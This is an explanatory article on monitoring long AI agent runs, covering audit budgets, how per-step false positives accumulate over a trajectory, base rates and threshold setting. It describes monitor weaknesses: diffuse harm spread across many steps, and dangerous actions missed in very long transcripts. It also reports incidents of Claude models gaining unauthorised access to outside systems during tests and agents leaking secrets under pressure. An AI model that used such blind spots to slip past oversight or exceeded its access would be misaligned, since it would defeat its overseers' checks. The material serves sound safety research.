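# Audit budgets and accumulating false positives in the monitoring of long AI agent runs

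## Steps, trajectories, deployments and the reviewers' hours

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act on a computer system, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or starting other agents. Companies now give agents jobs that last hours, days or weeks, such as writing software, running experiments or checking a bank's new clients. An agent on a long job may take thousands of actions, and some can do damage, either because the agent misread its instructions or because it pursued an aim its developers never intended. Some companies therefore use a second AI system, called a monitor, to check records of their agents' actions and flag suspicious cases. People then review some of those cases.

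Long jobs are hard to monitor because the number of flags, the cases a monitor picks out, grows with the number of steps agents take, while the number of reviewers does not. The harm may also not be visible in any single step.

### The record an agent leaves

A step is one action by an agent, such as a tool call or a command, together with its result. It includes the result because the action alone is often ambiguous. For example, a command to delete a folder matters much less if the system refused it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) divide the records of real coding sessions in much the same way in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, joining each tool call to its result.

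A trajectory is the full ordered record of one agent run, from the assigned task to the last step. Company documents often use "transcript" for roughly the same thing. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one trajectory in detail. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief in machine learning and had to produce a finished paper. It made 554 tool calls, launched 79 sub-agents (helpers that each take on part of the job) and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them from the sub-agents. Treating only the lead agent's record as the trajectory therefore leaves out most of the work. If each sub-agent's run is counted separately, this one run becomes 80 trajectories. Either convention can work, as long as whoever reports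 the count also states the convention.

A full record of a run is also an ideal. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that if a company logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the data becomes impractically expensive, and that the data is often held by several firms that do not share it. Reviewers cannot examine unlogged steps, so any calculation about review assumes a reasonably complete record.

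A deployment, finally, is all the trajectories that an agent system produces over a stated period: everything one company's coding agents did on a given Tuesday, say. (In ordinary usage the word means releasing a system for use. Here it means the resulting body of activity.)

### Why people read so little of it

The obvious reason is volume. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the company ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens. By a rough conversion, one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

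Pistillo and colleagues also gather what companies have disclosed about human review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. Since monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, the platform must produce some 50 to 100 million a week, of which people review at most one in a million. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding trajectories were escalated for review. Each company chooses its own metrics and discloses them voluntarily, so the figures can't be used to rank the two, but they do show that people review only a very small fraction of what agents do.

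Anthropic described how monitor flags reach human reviewers in an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Filters first remove common sources of false alarms, then a tool summarises what is left and brings the most concerning actions to researchers' attention. The researchers review on the order of 50 trajectories a week by hand.

More reviewers would help, but a company cannot add them as fast as it adds agents. Pilditch and colleagues call this the human attention bottleneck. A reviewer needs knowledge of the subject, which is scarce, and has to connect events that are far apart in the transcript. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an agent drops incomplete records from a data set. The choice may be reasonable, or it may change which population the analysis describes, and the evidence for deciding is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.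 The bank in Srikumar and Nguyen has a similar problem. When a monitor flags an agent's handling of a new client, somebody must work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Computer security analysts have dealt with such queues for years. They face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. Reviewer overload changes where a company should set its alarms.

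### What a monitor produces

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a monitor that is a separate AI model, which reads transcripts of an agent's actions and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide what to do about it. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted and does not intercept anything, whereas other monitors work while the agent is still running. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about their offline monitoring, so most public knowledge of the practice comes from them.

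A monitor usually decides what to flag by giving each step or trajectory a suspicion score, which is higher the more harmful the step or trajectory looks. One monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) specifies a score from 0 to 100, where 0 means the actions fit the agent's task and are not suspicious at all, and 100 means they are highly suspicious and likely malicious. The threshold is the score at or above which the monitor raises a flag. With a threshold of 70, the monitor flags a step that scores 71 for review but not one that scores 69. Another prompt in the same paper includes the reminder that "human attention is limited", which rules out flagging every conversation.

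A score of 80 means an 80% chance of harm only if somebody has checked the scores against known cases and found that about 80% of the items with that score were harmful. Without such a check, the scores only rank the items, which is enough for setting a threshold.

A monitor's step scores can be combined into a score for the whole trajectory in different ways. Under the maximum rule, a trajectory gets the score of its most suspicious step. Under the sum rule, it gets the total or the average of all its step scores. A monitor may also read the whole trajectory and give it one score directly.

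Whatever the scoring, a flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of a flag. Suppose that a monitor goes through 500 trajectories, of which 10 are in fact harmful:

| | Harmful (10) | Harmless (490) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | True positive: 8 | False positive: 49 |
| Monitor does not flag it | False negative: 2 | True negative: 441 |

Four quantities come out of this table.

- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
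- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 490, or 10%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are in fact harmful, here 10 of 500, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, here 8 of 57, or about 14%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that the monitor flags, which people often confuse with the share of flags that are false. In the table, the false-positive rate is 10%, but 86% of the flags are false because harmless trajectories far outnumber harmful ones. Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful trajectories but also flags more of the harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse.

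The table presents harmfulness as a known fact about each item, but in practice someone has to establish it through an audit, which is a human examination of a step, a trajectory or a group of trajectories. The audit budget is the reviewer time available in a period, or the number of audits that can be done in that time. A flag prevents no harm unless someone audits it, and even then the auditor may fail to recognise the harm. Automated filters can also discard transcripts that a monitor has already flagged, as GovAI notes. A company therefore ultimately cares about the effective detection rate, which is the chance that a harmful trajectory is flagged, reaches a reviewer and is judged harmful. This rate can be far lower than the monitor's true-positive rate.

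### A company with ten reviewers

Suppose from here on a company of the following size. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual firm.

- Its agents produce 1,000 trajectories a day of 2,000 steps each, which makes 2 million steps.
- It has ten reviewers with six working hours each, or 3,600 minutes a day between them.
- A reviewer needs 3 minutes to check a step and 60 minutes to check a whole trajectory. The daily budget therefore pays for 1,200 step audits or 60 trajectory audits, or for some mixture, such as 600 steps and 30 trajectories.
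- One trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, which means one every ten days on average.

Trajectories of 2,000 steps are long but realistic. Pilditch and colleagues describe agents that work for days or weeks and execute thousands of tool calls. The base rate is the least certain of the numbers, and would be for a real company too, because every count of harm leaves out the harm that nobody found.

With this budget the reviewers can check 0.06% of the steps or 6% of the trajectories. They would need more than 16,000 additional reviewers to check every step, or about 157 to check every trajectory. A trajectory audit is also less thorough than a step audit. The reviewer has an hour for 2,000 steps, or 1.8 seconds per step, while a close reading at 3 minutes a step would take 100 hours. The reviewer therefore follows the general course of the run, skips most of it and stops where something looks odd.

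Even so, the 6% of trajectories these reviewers can open is at least 60,000 times the share that Pistillo and colleagues derive for Anthropic, though transcripts there may be much shorter than 2,000 steps.

The example also shows why an error rate means nothing until somebody names its unit. Say that a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%. If that is 1% per trajectory, the monitor wrongly flags about 10 trajectories a day, and the reviewers can audit them all in 600 minutes, a sixth of their time. If it is 1% per step, the monitor wrongly flags about 20,000 steps a day. Auditing those would take 60,000 minutes, nearly 17 days of the whole team's work, and the next morning would bring 20,000 more. (The chance that a harmless trajectory contains at least one false flag also climbs steeply with its length.)

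Coverage figures also depend on the unit being counted. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on only a quarter of the exchanges in which its most common kinds of agent took actions, but the monitor covered the majority of prompts from those agents because most transcripts are many actions long. Pilditch and colleagues list the unit of analysis, whether single tool calls or chains of actions, among the analyst's choices that can sway the findings.

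### Harm in one step and harm in many

The one harmful trajectory in 10,000 can be a concentrated or a diffuse attack. In a concentrated attack, one or a few steps cause the harm and stand out, such as wiping a backup or sending a file of passwords to an outside address. In a diffuse attack, the harm is spread over many steps or many trajectories, each of which looks nearly harmless. For example, if a cashier keeps a few cents from every sale for a year, no single receipt shows the loss. The word "attack" comes from computer security and suggests intent, but the counting is the same whether or not the agent meant harm.

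Spreading the harm over more steps raises the base rate per step, while the base rate per trajectory stays at one in 10,000. If a single step carries all the harm, one step in 20 million is harmful, and the company's agents take ten days to produce that many steps. If the harm is spread over 200 of the trajectory's 2,000 steps, one step in 100,000 is harmful. Harmful steps are then 200 times as common, which should make them easier to find, but a reviewer who studies one for three minutes may see nothing wrong with it, and may well be right about that step on its own.

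## How a small false-positive rate per step grows with length

Suppose that the company's monitor scores every step and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. It then passes over any single harmless step with probability 1 − f. If its mistakes on different steps are independent, it passes over two harmless steps with probability (1 − f)^2, and over all n steps of a harmless trajectory with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that it flags a harmless trajectory at least once is therefore

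1 − (1 − f)^n.

When f is 0.1%, a harmless trajectory of 10 steps has a 1% chance of at least one false flag. At 100 steps the chance is about 10%, and at the company's 2,000 steps it is 86%. The monitor is equally accurate in all three cases, but a longer run gives it more chances to make a mistake. About half of all harmless trajectories contain at least one false flag once their length reaches 0.69 divided by f, which is about 690 steps for this monitor.

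The formula gives the false-positive rate per trajectory under the maximum rule, where one flagged step is enough to flag the whole run.

### Flags and flagged trajectories

The expected number of false flags in a harmless trajectory is a different quantity, nf. While nf is well below 1 the two nearly coincide, because a trajectory with one false flag rarely has a second. Above 1 they separate. The share of flagged trajectories can't exceed 100%, while the number of flags keeps growing in proportion to length. For the company's 1,000 trajectories a day, of 2,000 steps each, the figures are:

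| False-positive rate per step | False flags per harmless trajectory | Harmless trajectories with at least one | False flags a day | Falsely flagged trajectories a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | nearly 100% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 86% | 2,000 | 865 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 18% | 200 | 181 |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 2% | 20 | 20 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step, the false flags alone exceed what the ten reviewers can check in a day, which is 1,200 steps or 60 trajectories. At 0.01%, they could check the 200 flagged steps in 600 minutes, but reading the 181 trajectories that contain them would take 10,860 minutes, three times the time available. The reviewers can read all the flagged trajectories in a day only at 0.001%, and this still takes a third of their time.

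Which rate matters depends on what a flag triggers. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, points out that if each flag sends one action to a reviewer, the rate per action determines the workload. If a flag halts the agent, the share of runs with at least one flag matters instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each of the coding agent's tool calls before it runs and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent tries another approach, and the user gets a prompt only if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the full system had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and its first stage alone had 8.5%. At the 0.4% rate, if the errors were independent, a harmless run would have a 50% chance of at least one wrong block by its 173rd call, and a run of 2,000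 calls would have eight on average. The agent may lose little time to eight wrong blocks if it can work around them, but a system that stopped the agent at the first flag would stop almost every run of that length.

The chance of a false positive also grows with the number of trajectories in a deployment. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a comparable case with people in place of trajectories. A system checks each person for 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The system raises an alert only at 15 matches, three times the number expected by chance. An innocent person has roughly a 1 in 4,400 chance of triggering an alert, yet a city of a million innocent people would produce about 226 alerts. By the same reasoning, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the company's trajectories is practically certain to raise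 a false flag every day.

### Working back from the trajectory to the step

A company is more likely to start from the share of harmless trajectories it can afford to flag. Call that share a. Solving the formula for f gives the rate it can allow per step:

f = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/n).

To flag only 1% of harmless 2,000-step trajectories, the monitor can raise no more than about 5 false flags per million steps. The company runs 2 million steps a day, so that limit allows about 10 false flags a day.

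Statisticians have the same problem when they run many tests, any of which could come out positive by chance. Their Šidák correction is this inverted formula. The Bonferroni correction is simpler and sets f to a divided by n. Here Šidák allows 5.03 false flags per million steps and Bonferroni allows 5.00, so the choice hardly affects the threshold.

Šidák's formula gives the exact chance of at least one false positive when errors are independent across checks. Bonferroni's formula gives an upper bound that holds for any pattern of errors, because that chance is never more than the sum of the false-positive rates of the individual checks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) sets out both relations for monitors of AI agents. A 5% false-positive rate per check becomes 23% over five independent checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Without independence, the combined rate can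 be anywhere from 5% to 5% times the number of checks, up to 100%.

Either correction raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more harmful steps. The increase depends on how far apart the scores of harmless and harmful steps are. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width and that the average harmful step scores three standard deviations above the average harmless one, which is good separation for a monitor by most standards.

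| False-positive rate allowed per step | Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Harmful steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 24% |
| 0.0005% (5 per million) | 4.4 | 8% |

If the company's trajectories had 20 steps each, the monitor could catch 39% of harmful steps while flagging 1% of harmless trajectories. With 2,000 steps each and the same 1% limit, it would catch only 8%, so an attack with a single harmful step would usually get through. If a trajectory contained ten harmful steps and detections were independent, the monitor would flag at least one of them 56% of the time.

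Low false-positive rates may be harder to reach with real scores than with bell curves. If a monitor scores steps from 0 to 100 and gives one harmless step in a thousand the full 100, any threshold that can still trigger the alarm has a false-positive rate of at least 0.1%. The Claude Code classifier would have to cut its false positives 800-fold to reach 5 per million. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that the classifier, at the setting tested, already missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

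Raghav measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed leaks in an experiment where one AI agent held a secret, such as an access token, and another kept asking for it over as many as 20 rounds. Raghav trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the first agent's internal activations, to recognise the moment just before the agent gave in. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary model calls, the probe flagged 33 of the 38 test runs that ended in a leak, at or before the leak. It also flagged 30 of the 51 runs in which the agent never gave in. A stricter threshold cut those 30 runs to 2, but caught only 10 of the 38 leaks. Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test runs themselves, so it would probably do worse on new runs, and with so few leaks its catch rate could be anywhere from 3% to 58%.

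### When false flags cluster

The figures for flagged trajectories in the first table assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that all its false flags fall in 5% of the trajectories, where it wrongly flags 2% of steps. Its average rate is still 0.1% per step (5% of 2%), and the company still gets 2,000 false flags a day. But these flags fall in about 50 trajectories, with 40 in each, whereas independent mistakes would have spread them across 865. The reviewers could audit all 50 in 3,000 minutes, well under the time they have in a day.

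If a monitor has a false-positive rate of f per step, it raises an average of nf false flags over a harmless trajectory of n steps, whether or not its mistakes are independent. But the share of harmless trajectories that get flagged can vary enormously depending on how the mistakes are distributed. It can also be higher than the formula for independent mistakes gives. For example, a monitor that always flagged the single oddest step of each 2,000-step run would have a false-positive rate of 0.05% per step. Independence predicts that 63% of harmless trajectories would get a flag at that rate, but this monitor would flag all of them.

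Measurements so far suggest that false positives cluster in some runs. In Raghav's test, the runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, 69% of these runs should have had at least one flag, but 59% did. This is weak evidence on its own, because the margin of error with 51 runs is about 13 percentage points either way.

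Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, found a wider gap. Shavit had a language model list the tools each user's request should need in a plan, then used ordinary code to check every tool call against it. On test tasks with no attack, the strictest version flagged 26.5% of calls but only about 41% of tasks. The runs were three to five calls long, so if flags were independent, between 60% and 79% of tasks would have had at least one.

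In Shavit's design, if the plan leaves out a tool that the job needs, the check flags every call to that tool and may flag later calls that depend on the first. A language-model monitor can repeat a mistake in the same way. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a way of condensing long trajectories before judging them, reports that most false positives came from mistaking security vocabulary such as "webshell" for a violation. Such words will appear throughout a run that repairs a hacked server but may never appear in one that formats invoices.

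The false-positive rate also depends on how the agent behaves. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes 4,160 harmless sessions in which agents running on 13 models looked up stored facts and sent a status email. A detector for tampered memories wrongly flagged 41% of the sessions, and the rate depended on the model. Gao found that false alarms clustered in one group of tasks. One monitor's false-positive rate was 14% in that group and under 3% overall, though it raised only two false alarms in total.

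One can express this effect as the number of independent checks that would have flagged the same share of trajectories. In the invented case with all the flags in 5% of trajectories, 2,000 steps count as only about 51 independent checks. By the same calculation, the 23 calls in Raghav's runs count as about 17, and the three to five calls in Shavit's as fewer than two. If a monitor misreads a test command that the agent runs 300 times, the resulting errors are not independent. For the same reason, adding up suspicion over similar steps yields less evidence than adding it up over the same number of independent steps. The equivalent number depends on both the threshold and the task, so a company can't measure it once and use it in the formula for every monitor it runs.

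### When the rate itself changes with length

The formula also holds f constant throughout the run. A monitor that reads each step together with everything before it has far more text to process by the end, and its accuracy may change as a result. If f varies between steps, the chance of at least one false flag depends on the sum of the rates at all steps. For example, if f rises steadily from 0.01% at the first step to 0.1% at the last, the monitor flags 67% of harmless 2,000-step trajectories. A team that had measured f only on opening steps would have expected 18%.

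In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that read a whole transcript and give it one score from 1 to 5. The transcripts came from a benchmark task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They lengthened the transcripts from under 10,000 tokens to more than 50,000 by adding harmless email and file searches. They then made pairs that differed only in one violation, such as a payment to an address that was one letter off or a forbidden sum split into three transfers. The monitors were seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation.

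In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, the ordinary monitors gave higher scores to harmless transcripts than to harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the two average scores shrank to almost nothing in the longest group. Yang and colleagues restored most of the gap by having one model extract the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judge only the ledger. With that method, the gap stayed above 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in the longest transcripts.

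These are average scores, which don't translate directly into a false-positive rate. The average for harmless runs could rise from 1.5 to 2.5 without any more transcripts reaching a threshold of 4. The added searches also changed the content of the transcripts as well as their length. For three of the four types of violation, they made up more than half of the longest transcripts, and the monitors may have reacted to an agent that kept searching for no clear reason.

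In much longer transcripts, the opposite problem appears, and monitors miss dangerous actions. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger placed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before a coding agent's subtly dangerous action. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as when it occurred on its own. Repeating reminders of what to look for throughout the transcript reduced the misses somewhat. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts so that each model flagged under 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure that rate precisely enough to show whether false positives rose or fell with length.

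One study found that monitors were too suspicious of long transcripts, and the other found that they were not suspicious enough. The studies used different models, tasks and lengths, so neither settles whether f rises or falls with length in a given company's monitor. In both studies, the monitor became worse at telling harmless transcripts from harmful ones. Once the two kinds receive similar scores, a fixed threshold tends to flag both or neither. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors in three test environments often did better when they received less information, which supports the idea that the amount of text is part of the problem.

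A monitor's false-positive rate can also shift when its developer updates the underlying model. A company would want to detect this shift, but a test repeated after every new result accumulates false alarms just as a monitor does. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect with an AI judge that scored a stream of 1,200 chatbot answers or summaries. After every fifth item, the judge also rescored one item from a fixed, human-rated set. A standard statistical test compared the judge's recent scores on the fixed set with its earlier ones. The test had a nominal error rate of 5%, and Li reran it after each new score without correcting for the repetition.

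In the streams where nothing had changed, the uncorrected test raised a false alarm in 75% of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 67% on the summaries. A test designed to stay valid however often it is checked raised one in 3%. In the streams where the judge changed at item 300, some of the uncorrected test's apparent detections came before the change, in 16 of 60 runs in one set and 10 of 60 in the other.

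False alarms clustered here as well, because successive tests shared most of their data. Each stream allowed up to 240 tests, and 240 independent tests at 5% would have raised a false alarm in almost every stream. The overlapping tests raised one about as often as 20 to 30 independent tests would, which was still often enough to make the alarm useless. Li also tried an older method for detecting change and set its threshold on 60 whole streams in which nothing had changed. It gave false alarms in 8% and 3% of runs but missed most of the subtler changes in the judge.

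### Counting whole trajectories

A company can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring the false-positive rate on whole trajectories. It runs the monitor over harmless trajectories that weren't used to build it and records the highest step score in each. To flag 5% of harmless trajectories, it picks the threshold that only 5% of those highest scores reach. Each trajectory contributes one number, so the method works however the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. *E-valuator* (2025) sets thresholds for checking AI agents in this way, with a margin for sampling error.

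*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this method with Bonferroni's for checking whether an image generator is reproducing a picture from its training data. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole process within the chosen limit. But Bonferroni's can be far too strict when false flags are clustered. In the invented case above, where all the false flags fell in 5% of trajectories, a monitor with an average rate of 0.1% per step already meets a 5% limit per trajectory. Bonferroni's correction would require a rate of 0.0025%, which is 40 times stricter, and the company would miss more harm as a result.

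Gao shows that the method needs at least 59 independent harmless trajectories to establish with 95% confidence that a threshold flags no more than 5% of such trajectories. A smaller sample is too likely to contain none of the highest-scoring 5%. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 299. At an hour each, the ten reviewers would need five days to confirm that 299 trajectories are harmless. They could save most of that time by drawing the sample at random from ordinary work and auditing only the trajectories the monitor flags. If the company's guess of one harmful trajectory in 10,000 is about right, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of containing any.

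A large number of steps doesn't make up for a small number of independent runs. The 10,000 tool calls behind the 0.4% figure for Claude Code could come from thousands of short sessions or from five sessions of 2,000 calls each. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent either, because they tend to trigger the same false flags. In one of Gao's tests, on software for managing customer records, the runs available for setting a threshold covered only 23 independent harmless task types, so Gao didn't set one.

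The sample used to set a threshold must also resemble the work being monitored. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate, but they gave rates between 18.7% and 20% on a fresh set of tasks. Raghav set the stricter threshold on the runs used to train the probe, with a target of about 5%, but it flagged 29% of the new runs in which the agent never gave in.

A single overall false-positive rate can hide the effect of trajectory length. Suppose that a monitor flags 0.01% of harmless steps independently, and that nine in ten of a company's harmless trajectories have 100 steps while the rest have 2,000. The monitor wrongly flags 2.7% of all these trajectories, but 18% of the long ones. A company should therefore report the rate separately for each range of lengths, along with the number of harmless trajectories used to measure it. The longest range will usually have the fewest. If a monitor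 has flagged none of 40 harmless trajectories of more than 5,000 steps, its true false-positive rate on such trajectories could still be as high as 7%.

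## Why most flags are false when real harm is rare

A company that has measured its monitor's false-positive rate on whole trajectories still can't tell how many of its flags are worth a reviewer's hour. That also depends on how much harm there is to find. Write b for the base rate, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate, all per trajectory. Of N trajectories, Nb are harmful, and the monitor flags tNb of them. The other N(1 − b) are harmless, and the monitor flags fN(1 − b) of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

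precision = tb / (tb + f(1 − b)).

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose that the company with ten reviewers has a monitor that flags 1% of harmless trajectories and 37% of harmful ones. In ten days its agents produce 10,000 trajectories, of which one is harmful. The monitor raises about 100 false flags and, on average, 0.37 true ones, so about one flag in 270 is true. The reviewers audit ten flags a day, so they find a harmful trajectory about once every 27 days, provided they recognise it.

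The company could lower the threshold until the monitor flags 67% of harmful trajectories and 6% of harmless ones. (Both settings are possible for one monitor if its scores follow bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart.) Checking the flags would then take all 60 trajectory audits the team can do in a day. A true flag would arrive every 15 days on average, and precision would fall to about one in 900.

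A flag at the stricter setting is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds of harm by t/f, which is 37. But the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they only rise to 1 to 270. Precision also moves almost in proportion to the base rate, which is only a guess:

| Base rate | Precision when the monitor flags 1% of harmless and 37% of harmful trajectories | Precision when it flags 6% and 67% |
|---|---|---|
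| 1 in 100 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 9,000 |

For half the flags to be true, f must equal tb/(1 − b), which is close to t times the base rate. To meet that target, even a monitor that caught every harmful trajectory could flag at most one harmless trajectory in 10,000, and one that caught 37% could flag at most one in 27,000. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because t falls as well. With the bell curves above, half the flags would be true only at a threshold so high that the monitor caught one harmful trajectory in 3,000. At one harmful trajectory every ten days, the first catch would take about 80 years on average.

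Test sets tend to hide the problem because researchers fill them with the cases they want to study. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested detectors for agents that quietly leave a task unfinished. Of their 165 runs, 144 were failures. At a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs, their combined detector caught 63% of failures, and 98% of its flags were correct. They calculate that, with the same error rates, only 25% of flags would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. They advise choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

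Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, avoid the common F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test set. They instead report how much harm a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless transcripts. This makes monitors comparable, but the 10% limit is generous, since it would allow up to 100 false flags a day at the company, which has 60 audits.

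### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security met this problem a generation ago. Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. An intrusion detector is software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. The argument imagines a small office network and starts from four premises:

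- The network writes about 1,000,000 log records a day.
- It suffers one or two attempted intrusions a day. The calculation uses two.
- An intrusion leaves traces in ten records on average, so 20 records in a million, or one in 50,000, belong to an intrusion.
- One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms and can cope with only a few, especially if many are false.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. About 66% of its alarms are then real. (The 1999 paper misprints this as 0.66%.) If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure drops to 58%, so a large loss of detection changes it little. The false-positive rate matters far more. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of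 alarms are real.

In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared the required false-positive rate of one in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Those that flagged anything unusual did worst, while some that searched for known attack patterns came close to the required rate. But Axelsson suspected that the tests made the pattern-based detectors look better than they were, because the harmless traffic in the final test resembled traffic their designers had already seen.

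The premise about volume applies easily to agents. Each day, the company's agents take two steps for every log record the office writes. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would write more records, while intrusions would not increase as quickly.

The base rate carries over less well to agents. Axelsson called the assumed probabilities subjective, but outsiders keep trying to break into networks, so the office faces a fairly steady supply of attacks. Harm from an agent comes from the company's own systems and can occur in clusters. In 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One partner had built all the tests involved, and each had been left connected to the internet by mistake. An average over all of Anthropic's transcripts would have badly understated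 the risk in those tests. A company that knows which jobs are dangerous should therefore calculate precision for them separately.

Axelsson also fixed the unit of analysis at ten records and admitted that this avoided a difficulty. The company's base rate is far lower per step than per trajectory, but the limit on false flags over a given period is the same in either unit. If harm occurs once every ten days, half the flags can be true only if the monitor raises at most one false flag every ten days.

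The premise about the officer is the hardest to apply to agent monitoring. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on research about people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its signals were false. A reviewer whose whole job is to work through a queue may tolerate many more false flags than an officer who is interrupted by each alarm, although reviewers also miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare.

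### A review of 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published one of the few reviews of what a queue of flagged agent sessions contains. Its detector reads an agent's whole session, including the request, the actions and their results, and looks for cyber misuse by the person directing the agent. The company ran it on a fixed set of internal data, and reviewers went through 610 flagged sessions:

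| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8%, depending on how the 28 open cases turn out.

Most of the false flags fell on legitimate work that involved the same operations as an attack. Snowflake lists defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system logs and code for optimisation. An engineer who reviews a system's defences looks for the same weaknesses as an intruder, and one way to check permissions is to try to open something and see whether the system blocks it. Such work differs from an attack because somebody authorised it, but the transcript may not include evidence of that. Snowflake found that the detector's confidence was a poor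 substitute for this context. If so, a higher threshold would discard real cases along with false ones.

Snowflake says that these figures do not measure the detector's accuracy in production. The review covered only sessions the detector selected, so it cannot measure how much misuse the detector missed. Snowflake also does not give the number of sessions the detector read, which is needed to calculate the false-positive rate. If the detector separated good sessions from bad as well as the example company's monitor does at its stricter setting, a precision of 3.4% would imply that about one session in 1,000 was bad, ten times the base rate in the example.

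Anthropic's search for more incidents like the four it already knew about shows how low precision can go when a filter is deliberately broad. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, without looking for harm. Claude then reviewed those transcripts, which were too many for people to read, and found the four known incidents again but nothing else as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, about one in 1.3 million of the selected transcripts.

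### Why few flags do not mean few misses

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitoring of internal coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories. Many of them came from the company's own deliberate tests. Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that 757 of the 1,197 transcripts flagged as high risk in a scan of chats for dangerous biology came from Anthropic's own teams.

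Alerts from tests shouldn't count as either true or false positives when the company calculates precision, because the monitor was right to raise them but there was no real harm to find. They are useful for estimating the true-positive rate if the company also counts the tests that the monitor missed.

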